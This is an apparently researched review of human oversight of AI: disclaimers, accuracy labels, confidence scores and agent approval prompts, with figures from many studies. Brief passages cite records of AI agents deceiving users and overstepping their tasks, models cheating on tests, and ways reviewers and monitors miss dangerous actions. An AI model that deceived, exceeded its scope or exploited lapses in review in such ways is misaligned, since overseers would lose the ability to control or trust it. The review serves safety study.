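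The team's average figures would be the same whether every member adjusted gradually or 40% went straight to the justified rate, another 40% followed within the month and the rest never changed. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) found signs of such a split in *The Belief Update Gate*, a reanalysis of data on 240 people who repeatedly saw whether an AI's answer was right and then restated how likely the AI was to be right in future. On average, these beliefs moved about half as far as a Bayesian benchmark. But 67.3% of the reports didn't move at all, and those that did changed by close to the benchmark amount.

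Biswas and colleagues caution that people who report the same confidence as before may still have changed their minds slightly. By their benchmark, a person who is 70% confident in an AI, and whose confidence is worth ten observations, should fall only to 64% after seeing an error and rise only to 73% after a success. Someone who answers in round numbers might report 70% every time. A strong warning justifies a change too large for rounding to hide, so each overseer's own acceptance rate would show who had not responded.

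## Do disclaimers and disclosures about an AI model change how people use it?

General disclaimers usually have little effect on how people use AI, although in some experiments they reduced the number of AI errors people accepted. Accuracy labels have a clearer benefit when people are choosing between AI systems, because they help people pick better ones, but people still overuse bad systems and underuse good ones. Overseers cannot tell from a disclaimer or a label which outputs are wrong.

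### What a disclaimer would have to change

The review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* distinguishes between scepticism (recognising that an answer may be wrong or need checking), verification (checking it against another source) and reliance (letting it affect a decision). People can be sceptical of an answer without ever checking it, and they can still miss an error when they do check.

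The review lists 18 studies of how people handle AI errors. It marks all of them as examining reliance, but only six as examining verification and two as examining scepticism. So when a disclaimer fails to change a decision, most of these studies can't show why.

General warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures the review covers, while descriptions of where a particular system tends to fail looked more promising. But only three of the 18 studies tested a general warning, and the review omits a set of experiments from the University of Deusto in Spain in which warnings worked better.

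### "ChatGPT can make mistakes"

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested the notice that ChatGPT's users see. They gave 186 medical students three cases, each written to fit two possible diagnoses. After choosing one diagnosis, students saw feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, in favor of the other and could then switch. Some students, chosen at random, also saw a prominent notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that they should check important information. Students who saw the notice switched 15.9% of the time, compared with 15.3% for those who didn't.

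The warning had little opportunity to reduce students' reliance on ChatGPT, because most of them ignored its advice anyway. On a scale from 0 (keeping one's own answer) to 1 (adopting the adviser's), they gave its advice an average weight of 0.15, half the average in earlier research on advice. Kıyak and colleagues suggest that the students already trusted ChatGPT too little for a warning to reduce that trust much further. The estimate of the warning's effect is also imprecise. The data are compatible with the warning more than halving the odds of a switch or more than doubling them. Since each case fitted both diagnoses, we also can't say whether a student who switched made a mistake.

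One result weakly suggests that the notice made students think. Among those who kept their diagnosis, 60% of the warned students explained why they disagreed with ChatGPT, compared with 51% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance.

*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) tested the same notice in a setting where the AI had more influence. In the first experiment, some of the 603 American participants, all adults, read a one-sided article by ChatGPT in favour of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and high earners benefit everyone. Reading it made people agree more with the theory. Adding ChatGPT's notice after the article did not significantly reduce that agreement, or people's trust in AI-generated information.

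Many participants in these experiments had probably seen the notice before, so their indifference may not be under-weighting.

### Sceptical of AI but persuaded by the article

Spearing and colleagues also tested a more detailed warning, a 174-word passage explaining that AI systems pick up biases from their training data and sometimes produce false claims. Participants who read it before the article trusted AI-generated information less, but the article influenced them as much as it did people who had read no warning.

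In a second experiment, with 620 people, the article cited invented experts and statistics. Participants read a warning, now 301 words long, that AI tools can invent this kind of evidence. Trust in AI-generated information fell again, but the drop in the article's influence was too small to rule out chance. A 77-word correction shown after the article did reduce its influence. The correction called the article's arguments misleading and gave some criticisms of the theory. When participants received both the warning and the correction, the researchers could no longer detect any influence from the article.

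These results separate knowing that AI is fallible from resisting a particular falsehood less clearly than the review suggests, because the correction did not work significantly better than the warning in the second experiment. Participants also had no source to check the article against. Spearing and colleagues suggest that the warned readers may have been more sceptical but unable to find the flaws because they didn't know enough economics.

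It is also hard to say how much the article should have influenced readers. They can judge an argument partly on its merits, whoever wrote it, and this one was about as persuasive when the researchers attributed it to a human author. In the first experiment, readers who agreed with the one-sided article hadn't necessarily made an error. The second experiment is a better test because the evidence in its article was fabricated.

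People trained in AI can still be misled by its errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI assessed fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT. Physicians who received suggestions with deliberate errors scored significantly lower than those who received error-free suggestions. The trial had no untrained group, so it doesn't show whether the course helped.

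### Better judgement or just less reliance?

A warning can stop people from accepting bad advice by making them accept less advice of any kind. Spearing and colleagues cite studies in which people rated headlines labelled as AI-generated less accurate, whether the headlines were true or false. This wastes good advice, though an overseer might accept that where errors are very harmful. Ideally, a warning would reduce reliance on bad advice without reducing reliance on good advice.

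*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) measured both effects with 400 participants. Each person answered two logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, and estimated the number of items in two jars. They answered alone first, then saw advice from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and answered again. The researchers deliberately chose advice that was often wrong.

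The researchers randomly assigned participants to see plain advice or one of three altered versions. One version ended with a disclaimer that readers should verify the information. Another highlighted words the model had been less certain of, and the third gave a hint instead of the answer. The table shows how often people followed advice on the logic questions when it conflicted with their first answer.

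| Version | Followed good advice | Followed bad advice | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 1.62 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 1.35 |
| Answer only hinted at | 58% | 37% | 1.54 |

A ratio of 1 means people followed good and bad advice equally often. The disclaimer was the only change that raised the ratio significantly. Highlighting and hinting reduced reliance on bad advice more than the disclaimer did, but people also seemed to follow less of the good advice.

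According to the review, this experiment is the most direct evidence that warnings change awareness more readily than behaviour. On Bo and colleagues' logic questions, by contrast, the disclaimer changed which advice people followed but did not significantly change how accurate they thought ChatGPT's advice was.

Still, the improvement could be due to chance. It comes from two questions, and overall accuracy was not significantly better with the disclaimer than with plain advice. Bo and colleagues compared this ratio with the ratio under plain advice 12 times, across different versions, tasks and ways of defining reliance on an estimate, and only one comparison was significant, narrowly. On the jar estimates, people who saw the disclaimer moved less towards the AI's figure but were not significantly better at telling good advice from bad.

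Bo and colleagues also warn that a disclaimer may lose its effect as people get used to it. Their participants saw the study's disclaimer four times in about ten minutes, and it was part of each answer, unlike a notice that stays at the bottom of a chat window.

### When people can easily check the AI

*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports the Deusto experiments, which used a task that people could do well without help. Participants looked at pictures of fictitious tissue samples and diagnosed a disease by judging whether dark or light cells predominated. An AI suggested a diagnosis for each of 60 pictures. It was right on 50 and wrong on the other ten, which all had 60% of their cells in one colour and 40% in the other. Participants then classified 25 more pictures without the AI.

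In the first experiment, some participants were told beforehand that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, some that 80% were correct, and some were told neither. In the other two, participants got a general warning that AI systems are not infallible and can be biased. The table shows the error rate on pictures with the mix that the AI always got wrong. The figures for the second experiment are averages across the groups that Vicente and Matute report.

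| Experiment | What participants were told | Errors with AI on | Errors after AI switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 people) | 20% of recommendations are wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | 80% of recommendations are correct | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| 2 (198 people) | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| 2 | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3 (243 people) | General warning | 32% | 15% |
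| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning, but no AI at any point | 4% | 6% |

In the first two experiments, warned participants copied fewer of the AI's errors. In the first, they also did no worse on the pictures where the AI was right, so they had not simply stopped listening to it. These results are better evidence for warnings than those from the logic questions, possibly because a sceptical participant could check the AI's answer just by looking at the picture again.

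The third experiment repeated the second and added a group that never had the AI. This time, the warning made no significant difference while the AI was on, and both groups with AI made far more errors on the misleading pictures than people without it. The AI helped with pictures that had the opposite mix, which people without it got wrong 13% of the time. But across all 60 pictures, people with AI were wrong about 6% of the time, compared with about 3% for people without it.

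These figures suggest that people responded partially to the warning. If a full response would have cut errors on the misleading pictures to 4%, the rate for people working without AI, then the warning removed about a tenth of the excess errors in the third experiment and about half in the second. Pooling the two experiments gives error rates of 24% with the warning and 32% without it, which means the warning removed about 30% of the excess. This estimate is rough because only the third experiment had a group without AI.

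Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning in their third experiment protected people once the AI was off. Unwarned participants still made significantly more errors than people who had never used the AI, while warned participants did not. But there was no significant difference between the warned and unwarned groups. The second experiment better supports a lasting benefit, because warned participants made fewer errors overall and the gap did not shrink significantly once the AI was off.

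### Is it better to state the error rate?

In the Deusto experiments, only the "20% wrong" group made significantly fewer errors than people told nothing, and only in the second half of the period with AI. The published summary says that emphasising the risk of error worked better than emphasising accuracy, but the difference between the "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups was not statistically significant.

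Earlier evidence on wording is mixed too. Vicente and Matute describe studies by Kim and Song in which people accepted less of an AI's advice after reading that it had a 20% error rate, and reading that it was 80% accurate had a similar effect. But a 2005 study by Lacson and colleagues found that the wording affected how people used an automated aid.

At the end of the first Deusto experiment, participants estimated how often the AI had been wrong. The true figure was 16.7%, which the researchers had rounded to 20% in the instructions.

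| What participants were told | Their average estimate of the AI's error rate |
|---|---|
| 20% of recommendations are wrong | 27% |
| 80% of recommendations are correct | 35% |
| Nothing about accuracy | 22% |

The people who were told nothing made the most accurate estimates of the AI's reliability, yet they copied the most errors. Overestimating its reliability therefore does not explain why they followed it, unless they changed their minds late in the experiment. They seem to have noticed that the AI was often wrong but not used that knowledge on the pictures where it mattered. Telling people an error rate may therefore help mainly by reminding them to look at the pictures for themselves.

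An average error rate can also mislead people about individual cases. This AI was wrong on every picture with one mix of colours and right on all the others, so the risk of error on any one picture was either 0% or 100%, not 20%. An overseer who spread their checking evenly would spend most of it on pictures the AI had got right.

### Can a disclaimer increase trust?

Some people may read an AI disclaimer as a sign of honesty or self-awareness, as some participants did in *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026). The study showed 52 people short paragraphs of advice about finance, health and AI, with or without a disclaimer, and collected written answers afterwards. One participant wrote that the disclaimer made the AI seem to know its limits, and that this increased their confidence in the information.

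This is a reason to test the idea properly, but weak evidence that it is true. Todkar doesn't report how many participants gave such answers, or whether average trust was higher with a disclaimer than without one. The ratings of the disclaimer's influence also have a serious flaw, because many participants were evidently rating something else. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants who had seen no disclaimer rated its influence on them at 3.12 on average. The highest average, for a disclaimer in bold type, was only 3.40.

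A disclaimer could be a sign of honesty if careful developers were more likely to publish one. But once every chatbot carries the same disclaimer, it can't help anyone tell a careful developer from a careless one. A company's advertising may also undermine its disclaimer. According to the review, promoting an AI tool as reliable or already vetted invites people to treat its answers as checked.

### Choosing between good and bad systems

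Information about a model as a whole can also help people choose between AI systems. Someone who knows which system is right more often can use that one without having to spot individual errors. *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people make this choice.

The 330 participants each made 30 decisions about whether a skin image showed cancer, whether to approve a loan and whether a hotel review was genuine. For each decision, they could choose for themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and poor ones 15%. Based on earlier studies, the researchers expected participants working alone to be right about 55% of the time. They paid participants for each correct decision, and replaced the set of systems after every decision so that nobody could find a good system and keep using it.

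Three, six or nine of the ten systems were poor, depending on the group. Some participants received no information about the systems, while others could see an accuracy score for each. Every good system had a high score, but so did a third of the poor ones, whose training data had hidden faults. A low score therefore always meant a poor system, while a high score only made a system more likely to be good.

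Bayes' rule shows what the scores were worth. If six of the ten systems are poor, two of those six have high scores, as do all four good ones. A system with a high score is then good with a probability of two-thirds, and the chance that its answer is right is

2/3 × 90% + 1/3 × 15% = 65%.

The table repeats this calculation for each group and compares it with the 55% that a typical participant could expect alone.

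| Poor systems out of ten | Right if chosen at random | Right if chosen by high score | Best policy for a typical participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% | Always delegate |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | Delegate only if scores are visible |
| 9 | 23% | 34% | Never delegate |

The scores helped people choose a system. With three poor systems, participants who saw scores got about 1.2 more decisions right out of ten than those who didn't. With six, they got about 0.8 more right, and with nine there was no significant gain. Erlei and colleagues infer that people used the scores less well when poor systems were common. Part of the decline was unavoidable. With nine poor systems, three of the four with high scores were poor, so even someone who used the scores perfectly would have chosen a poor system 75% of the time they delegated.

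But the scores did not significantly change how often people delegated. With six poor systems, a typical participant should have gone from never delegating to always delegating once scores were visible. Participants used the scores to decide which system to trust, but seem to have largely ignored them when deciding whether to trust any system at all.

Participants delegated less when more of the systems were poor, but they adjusted too little. Across people with and without scores, they delegated about 60% of decisions when three systems were poor, 48% when six were and 33% when nine were. That is a fall of 27 percentage points, while the best policy for a typical participant goes from always delegating to never delegating over the same range. Even a perfectly sensible group would have changed slightly less sharply than that, because some people were better at the tasks than others and those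 without scores had to delegate sometimes to learn how good the systems were.

People's beliefs about the systems followed a similar pattern. Participants without scores overestimated the number of poor systems when there were three, and underestimated it when there were six or nine. Their estimates did not improve significantly with experience. This fits the attention formula if people assume a middling number of poor systems by default.

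Erlei and colleagues also tested 30 people who saw both the accuracy scores and the quality of each system's training data. Nine of the ten systems were poor, but these participants could identify the good one with certainty. They rarely chose a poor system, yet they delegated only 57.7% of their decisions. By deciding the rest themselves, they got an average of about five fewer decisions right out of 30 than if they had delegated those too. Erlei and colleagues suggest overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust of AI as possible reasons, but did not test them.

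These results show that people can under-weight evidence that an AI system is reliable, as well as evidence that it is unreliable. A company may need to do more than publish accuracy figures and warnings if it wants its staff to rely on proven systems and not on bad ones.

The simulated market was much simpler than a real one. A system that is right 15% of the time on yes-or-no questions is far worse than a coin toss, and few real products are that bad. Good and mediocre products usually differ by less, so choosing badly would do less harm but would also be harder to notice. Participants also knew exactly how far they could trust the scores, which buyers of real systems rarely do.

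### Model cards and public trackers

Developers publish much of their information about a model's reliability in model cards and system cards. A model card describes a model's purpose, test results and known weaknesses. A system card gives similar information about a model together with its safeguards. Erlei and colleagues cite evidence that model cards vary widely in how informative and usable they are. They also note that developers, like dashboard vendors, have an incentive to leave out unfavourable results.

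In their experiment, participants saw the score when they moved the cursor over a system while choosing. A card is a separate, often long document that people have to find and open. The experiment therefore shows how people use a score that is in front of them, but not how many would read a card. Erlei and colleagues recommend putting short explanations of accuracy and data quality next to the decision.

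In many organisations, the overseer doesn't choose the system. A purchasing team might read the model card and use it to choose the best product available, while the people who review the product's outputs never learn about the weaknesses listed in it.

Outside organisations also publish reliability information. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports how often AI models cheat in tests by going outside the permitted scope or breaking an explicit rule. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists cases in which AI agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. One version listed 44 incidents, 25 of which involved both deception and overstepping the agent's task.

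An overseer can't read the risk directly from a disclaimer or a disclosure. UK AISI uses an automated monitor to find cheating, and describes its results as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. If a monitor flags cheating in 4% of tests, misses one case in three and never raises a false alarm, the true rate is 6%. A reader who takes the published 4% seriously but doesn't adjust it will still underestimate the problem.

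A list of incidents is harder to use, because it doesn't show how many times the agents behaved properly. A popular model may appear more often simply because more people use it. METR's list shows what can go wrong, which may help an overseer decide what to look for, but the overseer can't use its count of 44 to estimate how likely the next task is to go wrong.

If people use public trackers as they used the scores in the experiment, some of them will switch to another model after a bad result, but they won't check its outputs any more carefully. Switching will help only if the tracker's ranking holds for their own work. After a tracker publishes new results, a company that offers its staff several models could record which models they choose and how often they check the outputs. It would need to compare staff who had seen the results with staff who hadn't.

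## Do reviewers notice warning signs in individual AI outputs and actions?

Reviewers often approve a dangerous action even when the request itself shows the danger. In the Anthropic test mentioned earlier, only about one person in seven refused a plainly dangerous command. Long runs of harmless requests may make this worse, but people also approve bad requests in short sessions where such requests are common. People often respond to confidence scores on single answers, but a score can be a poor guide to whether the answer is right. Even when the scores are accurate, people tend to give the AI's predictions too little weight. In one large experiment, this was mainly because they overrated their own information.

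### One dangerous command in a session

Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, writes programs and runs commands on the user's computer. In manual mode, it asks the user for approval before it runs a command or changes a file. In August 2026 Anthropic published a test of how well people use these approval prompts. A research vendor hired professional testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, but the dangerous command never ran.

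Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6%) refused the command. The automatic check that can replace the approval prompts blocked 937 of the same commands, including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused only six that the check would have allowed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, barely more than the check alone.

Testers also did worse later in a session. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early, and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts.

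Anthropic's usage data are harder to interpret, because an approval rate doesn't show whether users refuse the dangerous commands. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many click without reading. But a careful user would also approve nearly every prompt if nearly every command were safe. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, the ideal approval rate would be 99.9%, and users who approve 97% could be refusing all of the dangerous commands or none of them.

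Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they are willing to push back on some requests. But they may reject a plan because it isn't what they wanted rather than because they spotted a danger. A plan also gives them more to disagree with than a single command does.

A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off, so nobody reads the command before it runs. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) reports that some users accept this risk because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of prompts per session.

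### Would people be more careful with something to lose?

The 13.6% figure has a sampling error of only about two percentage points, but we can't tell from the test whether developers at work would do better or worse. The testers had little reason to be careful, because a destructive command in a test environment would not have harmed them. A tester who noticed the danger might have approved the command anyway to get on with the job. But knowing that someone was evaluating them may have made testers more careful than usual.

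Anthropic also used an AI model to grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among the flagged sessions in which users approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action, such as deleting rows from a live database, that the user had not explicitly requested. Among those under the automatic check, 2.4% did. So people sometimes let serious harm through even when they have something to lose. But the sessions were not a random sample, and people who used the check may have differed from those who didn't, or used it for different work, so the gap is weak evidence of how much the check itself helped.

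The dangerous prompts in the test had no warning label, so testers could recognize the danger only by reading the command and understanding what it would do. Anthropic recorded only the decision, so an approval could have come from someone who never read the command, misunderstood it, or understood it and didn't care. Since the testers were professionals and the command was clearly dangerous, many probably didn't read it properly. If so, the result is better evidence that reviewers miss warning signs than that they notice them and adjust too little.

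Anthropic published the test in an article promoting the check, which it was about to make the default for most subscribers. The comparison with people counts only dangerous commands, so a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the check blocked by mistake in this test. These limitations weaken the case for the check more than they weaken the finding about people. Willison accepts that people who must constantly approve actions won't do it safely, but he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about how well the check resists attacks.

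### Fatigue, habit or the rarity of danger?

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who click "approve" many times stop paying close attention. They may be tired. They may also have formed a habit of clicking, which would persist after a rest, or have concluded from dozens of harmless prompts that dangerous ones are too rare to look for.

It can be reasonable to look less carefully for something rare. Suppose a reviewer initially believes that one approval prompt in 20 is dangerous, and holds that belief as firmly as if it were based on 20 earlier prompts. After 50 harmless prompts, Bayes' rule lowers the estimate to one in 70. Whether reading is still worthwhile depends on how much harm a command could do. If a prompt takes five seconds to read, reading always reveals the danger, and one prompt in 10,000 is dangerous, then reading is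 worthwhile only if the reviewer would lose more than about 14 hours of work to a dangerous command. A developer in a disposable test environment could sensibly stop reading, but someone whose agent can delete a company's live database should continue.

The fall from 17% to 5% doesn't show which explanation is right, or even that anyone's attention declined. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. Testers who click through quickly are more likely to reach a fiftieth prompt, and they may have been careless from the start. A better experiment would show each person several dangerous commands at random points. It could also test for tiredness by giving some people a break, and test the effect of expectations by telling others how common dangerous commands are.

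In interviews and a survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said that how closely they monitor an agent depends on how risky the task feels, how much they trust the agent, how much time they have and how tired they are.

People also approve bad actions in short sessions where such actions are common, so tiredness and rarity can't be the whole explanation. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked people from outside the software industry to supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond the task. Prompts described every action in plain language. The 34 people who had to decide on all 18 actions approved the seven overreaching ones 40% of the time.

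They did distinguish between the seven, approving 88% of requests to phone the airport to confirm a flight but only 21% of requests to post publicly that the user was travelling. Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes, since a person might welcome a phone call they hadn't asked for.

For another 44 people, an automatic reviewer allowed eight actions and left the other ten for them to decide, including all seven that went beyond the task. Cutting out routine prompts did not by itself make people stricter. They approved 46% of the seven, even though they had fewer prompts to tire them and most of the requests they saw deserved a refusal.

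Wanting a say in a decision evidently doesn't mean that a person will use it to refuse. A third group of 35 people set rules in advance for four types of action, such as spending money or deleting something. For each type, they could tell the assistant to go ahead, ask first or never do it. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, but when the assistant asked about actions that went beyond the task, they approved 67% of them. That approval rate is partly due to selection, because people who chose "never" for a type of action got no prompts about it.

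### Is the danger really visible?

A reviewer can't respond to a warning sign that the approval prompt leaves out. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* points out that these prompts show commands but not their effects on the user's files. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets whatever code the script contains run. Uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of the 290 reports the paper analysed.

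In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested how much the missing information matters. They gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. In one, an agent asks to send a file to an approved auditor. The request looks harmless, but the agent built the file from raw invoice data, and the user had said to send only summary totals. Each volunteer used one of four kinds of prompt.

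| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the next action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

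Missing evidence caused much of the failure with the short description. Reviewers who had the full log approved far fewer unsafe requests and only slightly fewer safe ones, so the log helped them tell the two apart. The further drop in the last row could be due to chance.

However, reviewers with all the evidence on screen still approved between a quarter and a third of the unsafe requests. They had only 12 decisions to make, and half the requests were unsafe, so neither long sessions nor the rarity of unsafe requests is a good explanation for these approvals. Some reviewers probably didn't understand the evidence. They scored 77% on questions about what was happening with the full log, and 82% with the combined effect stated.

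Yan's participants who decided on every action refused 60% of bad requests, and Hossain's volunteers given the short description refused 45%, compared with 13.6% in Anthropic's test. Bad requests were more common in the two smaller studies, at 39% and 50% of prompts, so the difference in refusal rates fits the idea that people are less vigilant when bad requests are rare. But the studies also differed in their participants, their tasks and what counted as a bad request, so the comparison can't show whether rarity caused the difference.

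### How much weight do people give an AI's prediction?

Reviewers who see an approval prompt still have to find the danger themselves. A confidence score helps by estimating how likely a particular answer is to be right, so a low score is a warning about that answer. The scores are calibrated if, for example, answers with a score of 80% are right 80% of the time.

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) tested how people use calibrated AI predictions. In their first experiment, 1,501 American adults each judged whether 30 statements drawn from Wikipedia were true, and earned more for accurate answers. They could search the web, and they saw an AI's estimate of the probability that each statement was true. The estimates came from GPT-4o, a leading model when the experiment took place in 2024, and the researchers adjusted them to match how often such statements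 were true.

Participants judged 73.5% of the statements correctly, almost the same as the 73.3% they would have got by copying the AI. But they did much better than the AI when its confidence was low, and worse when it was high.

| AI's estimate that the statement is true | Correct if people copied the AI | Correct when people decided |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% |
| 50% | 50% | 62% |
| 57% | 57% | 64% |
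| 81% | 81% | 79% |

Participants would have done better by following the AI whenever it gave a probability below 33% or above 69%, so they gave its confident predictions too little weight. Practice hardly helped, even though they learned the correct answer after every statement.

People could make this mistake because they distrust the AI, or because they think too highly of their own information. To separate these explanations, Agarwal and colleagues ran a second experiment in which people judged some statements with the AI's estimate and others without it. The judgements made without it showed how good people's own information was. The researchers could then estimate how much weight people gave to each source, using a formula based on log-odds, the logarithm of the odds that a statement is true:

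log-odds of the final judgement = *b* × log-odds from the AI + *c* × log-odds from one's own information.

If the statement is equally likely to be true or false at the outset and the two sources err independently, Bayes' rule sets both *b* and *c* to 1. Participants gave the AI a weight of 0.8 and their own information a weight of 1.6. An earlier study of professional radiologists, which Agarwal and colleagues cite, found weights of 0.26 and 0.87.

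Suppose that the AI puts the probability at 20%, while a person's own information points to 70%. The formula gives these results:

| Weights used | Weight on the AI | Weight on own information | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 1 | 1 | 37% |
| Fact-checking participants | 0.8 | 1.6 | 56% |
| Radiologists | 0.26 | 0.87 | 59% |

A person using either set of human weights would call the statement true when the evidence favours false. The fact-checkers would make this mistake mainly because they overrate their own information, and the radiologists because they neglect the AI. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting their participants' overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting their neglect of the AI would add only 0.1. Participants were overconfident even in their surest judgements, as 29% of the statements they called definitely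 false were true.

The researchers suggest that professionals judge their own abilities accurately but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves but are more open to advice. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists who were wrong when an AI was right switched to its answer only 10% of the time. This fits the pattern of professionals using advice too little, but it doesn't show whether distrust or overconfidence was the cause.

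A person's confidence also affects whether they accept an AI's answer. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that when its 27 participants disagreed with an AI, they adopted the AI's answer 82% of the time when they were least confident in their own, and 36% when they were most confident. That would be sensible if their confidence tracked their accuracy, but people as overconfident as the fact-checkers would reject good advice.

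### Trying less when the AI seems sure

Agarwal and colleagues also found that people put in less effort when the AI was confident. Participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI gave it a 50% chance of being true, and they searched for outside information less often.

The same people were giving the AI too little weight, even though their reduced effort looks like over-reliance. Both can happen because deciding whether to investigate is separate from deciding what to believe. A person might skip a web search because the AI seems sure, then overrule the AI on a hunch. Skipping the search is often reasonable, because the more reliable a prediction is, the less likely a search is to change the answer. The researchers estimate that the loss of effort reduced the accuracy of people's own information by only 0.1 percentage points on average,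 and by 2.7 points on statements the AI was confident were false.

A general warning not to trust the AI could have made these participants less accurate, since when the AI was confident they already gave it too little weight and their own judgement too much. The most useful warning sign was an estimate near 50%, and they responded to it fairly well. When the AI's estimate was between 25% and 75%, they spent only about one second less per statement than people who couldn't see it, a difference that could be due to chance.

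This works only if the estimates are accurate. If an AI becomes less reliable but its displayed confidence stays high, reviewers who respond to confidence as these participants did would spend the least time on the answers that most need checking. The experiment didn't test this case, because the researchers had calibrated the estimates.

Giving an AI too little weight also does more harm as the AI improves. In the August 2026 version of their paper, Agarwal and colleagues used their results to predict how people would do with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model. With web access, the model alone judged 86.4% of a sample of statements correctly. The predicted figure fell to 83.0% if people saw its estimates and made the final decision. For the older GPT-4o, the corresponding figures were 73.3% and 74.1%, so human judgement improved the results slightly. An overseer who overrules an AI too readily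 can therefore start to make results worse as the AI improves, even if the overseer's behaviour stays the same.

### Does a low score stop people accepting wrong answers?

In the fact-checking experiments, the displayed confidence was accurate. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues tested the effect of confidence labels that could mislead. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles. Participants answered each puzzle alone, then saw advice from a simulated AI, labelled high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The advice was right on 10 of the puzzles.

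The table shows how often people made a mistake relative to how often they responded correctly in the same situation. A figure above 1 means the mistake was more common.

| Displayed confidence | Gave up a right answer after wrong advice | Kept a wrong answer despite right advice |
|---|---|---|
| High | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| Medium | 0.07 | 1.44 |
| Low | 0.14 | 5.96 |

People were less likely to follow wrong advice when it was labelled low confidence than when it was labelled high confidence. But they also rejected most of the right advice that they needed when it was labelled low confidence. After people saw the advice, their accuracy rose by 20 percentage points when right advice was labelled high confidence and wrong advice low confidence, but by only two points when the labels were reversed.

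Participants seem to have given these labels more weight than they deserved. Of the 15 puzzles with a high or low label, the label matched the quality of the advice on only eight, which is hardly better than chance. But participants weren't told this, and it was reasonable to assume that "highly confident" advice was more reliable. Everyone also saw the same puzzles in the same order, so some of the differences may come from the puzzles. This might explain why participants resisted wrong advice better at medium confidence than at low.

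Other displays had less effect. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) tested three displays of a language model's uncertainty, ranging in detail from individual words to the whole output, against no display. People's average confidence in the model's answers was between 3.4 and 3.6 out of 5 in all four groups, with no significant difference. In every group, people were more confident when the model was right, so they could partly tell good answers from bad ones even without a display. The displays could still have changed how much people relied on the answers, which confidence ratings don't measure.

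Reviewers are sometimes right to ignore an AI's confidence score. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied a quiz tournament in which 23 experienced players worked in teams with AI partners. Each team gave an answer, saw the answers of two AI systems with their confidence scores and explanations, and then made a final choice. When asked which element is midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table, one system answered carbon with 93% confidence, and the other correctly answered nitrogen with 87%. Across the tournament, when a team and an AI disagreed, using the AI's score to decide between them worked little better than chance.

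These teams also under-used their AI partners slightly more often than they over-used them. They missed 3.9% of their chances to correct a wrong answer with an AI's help, and wrong AI advice misled them in 1.7% of cases. When one of the two systems agreed with a team's wrong answer, the team became less willing to consider the correct one, and the rate of missed corrections rose to 64.5%.

Scores as poor as these also make it hard to decide which answers a person should review. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani et al., 2026) found that a model's confidence was similar whether its answers were right or wrong. In the same study, some people answered the questions on which the model was least confident alone, while others saw the model's two most likely answers, each with an explanation. This help raised people's accuracy from 28% to 38%, about the same as the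 model's own. Accuracy rose by about 17 percentage points on questions the model had got right and by about five points on those it had got wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. So selecting doubtful answers for human review doesn't ensure that people will catch the errors.

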